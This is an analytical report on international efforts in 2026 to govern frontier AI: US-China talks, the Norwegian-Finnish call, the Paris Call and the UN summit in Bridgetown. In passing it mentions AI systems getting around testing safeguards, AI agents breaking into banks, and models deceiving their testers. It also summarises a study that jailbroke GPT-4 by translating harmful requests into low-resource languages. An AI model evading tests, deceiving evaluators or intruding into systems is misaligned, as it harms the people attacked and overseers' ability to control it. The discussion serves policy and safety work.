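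Small agreements between members and other countries extend this work. At a meeting on 12 November 2026, ministers committed to explore closer work between the British institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027.

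### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

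The channel between the United States and China includes the two governments whose consent matters most. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, a quick message might stop officials in Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The two governments could also discuss matters they would never raise in front of 190 other states. But the other states would learn only what the two chose to tell them, and either government could end the talks whenever relations worsened.

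### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It begins with recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real systems. It calls for companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also calls for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get scientific expertise.

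The third request is for UN members to consider founding an international institution, drawing on the mechanisms they already have. It would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch. They included two Finns and the President of the European Commission, so they represented 20 states, among them Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Press reports that 22 countries signed had counted each leader as a country. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France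 were missing from the first list. The call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined.

Those thresholds would be hard to agree on. The experts the OECD surveyed had already found that reliable measurements were lacking. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody has a similar figure for a model's ability to deceive its testers.

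The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected to the whole approach. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes its director, Matthias Spielkamp, as arguing that society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, but the European Union and the American government could already enforce European AI law and laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless conduct.

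Spielkamp is right that governments with authority over developers need not wait for the UN. An unauthorised intrusion may break existing law whether a person or an AI agent carried it out, though prosecutors might struggle to prove that anyone at the company intended it. Existing law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and it does little for a country such as Barbados that has no developer to prosecute. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate new arrangements, as long as they don't use the negotiations as an excuse to delay enforcement.

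### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury Secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The meeting produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

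It differs from the Norwegian and Finnish call mainly because companies signed it too. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

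The signatories also committed to a common evaluation framework that builds on the network of institutes. It would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They would put non-sensitive results into a public repository in a standard format, strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

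These promises fit frontier risks better than almost anything in the older organisations' texts. A standard format could make it harder for a company to describe a weekend of automated questions as a thorough test. But developers might argue that the most worrying results are too sensitive to publish, and the public repository could end up with mostly reassuring ones. Developers would have good reason to withhold details that help an attacker, but less reason to withhold the fact that a model had failed a test.

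Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which also noted that no official representative of the European Union took part. By 20 November, 17 states and ten developers had signed. Three days later, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

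*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA, which had helped write the blueprint for joint AI development, thought the text was too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the presidency's announcement. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, and that Britain planned to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes China, so a version of the Paris commitments might reach Beijing through it, probably in softer wording.

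Macron later suggested a stronger measure, which would require companies to accept the principles before they could sell in a market. This resembles the pressure that banks put on countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force. It could work if the European Union adopted it, because few developers would want to lose all their European customers. The requirement would still not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless it applied to everything the company builds.

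### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Organisers had expected about 150 participants, but Xinhua reported more than 250, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend. Military uses of AI were not on the programme, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the occasion to repeat his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

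Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as saying that "independent and credible oversight" should back it. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists six elements, and existing institutions already do some of the work that most of them require.

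| Element of the framework | Existing work it could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The G7's Hiroshima code and the Paris Call | Agreement beyond the governments and companies that support them |
| Common approaches to testing | Joint tests by the network of institutes | Most countries, including China |
| Safeguards and standards | ITU and OECD standards | An agreed level of acceptable risk |
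| Basic transparency | The OECD's questionnaire | Checks on the answers |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Agreements between some institutes and developers | A right of access |
| Help for every country to apply the framework | UNESCO's country assessments and the UN's capacity-building centres | Money |

The framework would not give anyone new legal powers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". This lack of legal force makes agreement within a year conceivable. Countries could use the framework to build their own institutions for AI safety, and a common vocabulary would help a small country compare developers' claims. Independent oversight is much harder to get without law, because the framework would give evaluators no right to insist on access if a developer refused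 to admit them.

It is also unclear how many governments support the plan. Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued the call as hosts, and the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome that others would have to accept. Gill described the Norwegian and Finnish call and the Paris Call as momentum for the summit, but a government can sign either without wanting a UN framework, so signatures should not be taken as support for one.

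The summit produced a Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but the main request reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) is for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants suggested regional pools of processors that would give each country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said they also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Governments similarly put capacity building ahead of safety in the consultation for the Global Dialogue.

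The emphasis was well founded. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. A ministry in one of the poorest countries might therefore have no team to call if an AI agent attacked it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres had proposed a global fund for AI capacity building, which would add to a UN-backed network of 27 centres.

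Local testing could also help with frontier risks directly. A brief that the UN panel published on the eve of the summit found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time when they could try several languages. Developers have improved their models since then, but a tester in Bridgetown may still find a weakness that one in San Francisco would miss.

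Mottley wanted protection that did not depend on the developer's goodwill. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a frontier company should pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to block that company's models in an emergency. She argued that the ability to stop a model should be a condition of its sale. Such a switch would help if a model that ran a Barbadian hospital's bookings misbehaved, but it would not stop an agent that attacked the hospital from servers abroad. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, also has little bargaining power over the terms of sale, so several Caribbean states would have a better chance if they negotiated together.

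In a conversation with Mottley, Guterres gave a broader reason for reform. He said power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for this shift. He still insisted the UN had the legitimacy to lead because the whole world belongs to it.

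As evidence of that reach, he said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since 193 states had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021. He may have been thinking of smaller forums, such as the G7 and the AI summits, in which most developing countries have not taken part.

Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that he also wanted to reform the international financial and trading systems because they still reflect the world of 1945. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A voluntary framework avoids that requirement but leaves the balance of power he criticized unchanged.

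Neither the UN's scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue has a clear mandate to negotiate the text of the framework. The General Assembly could give the job to one of them or set up a working group, perhaps in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.
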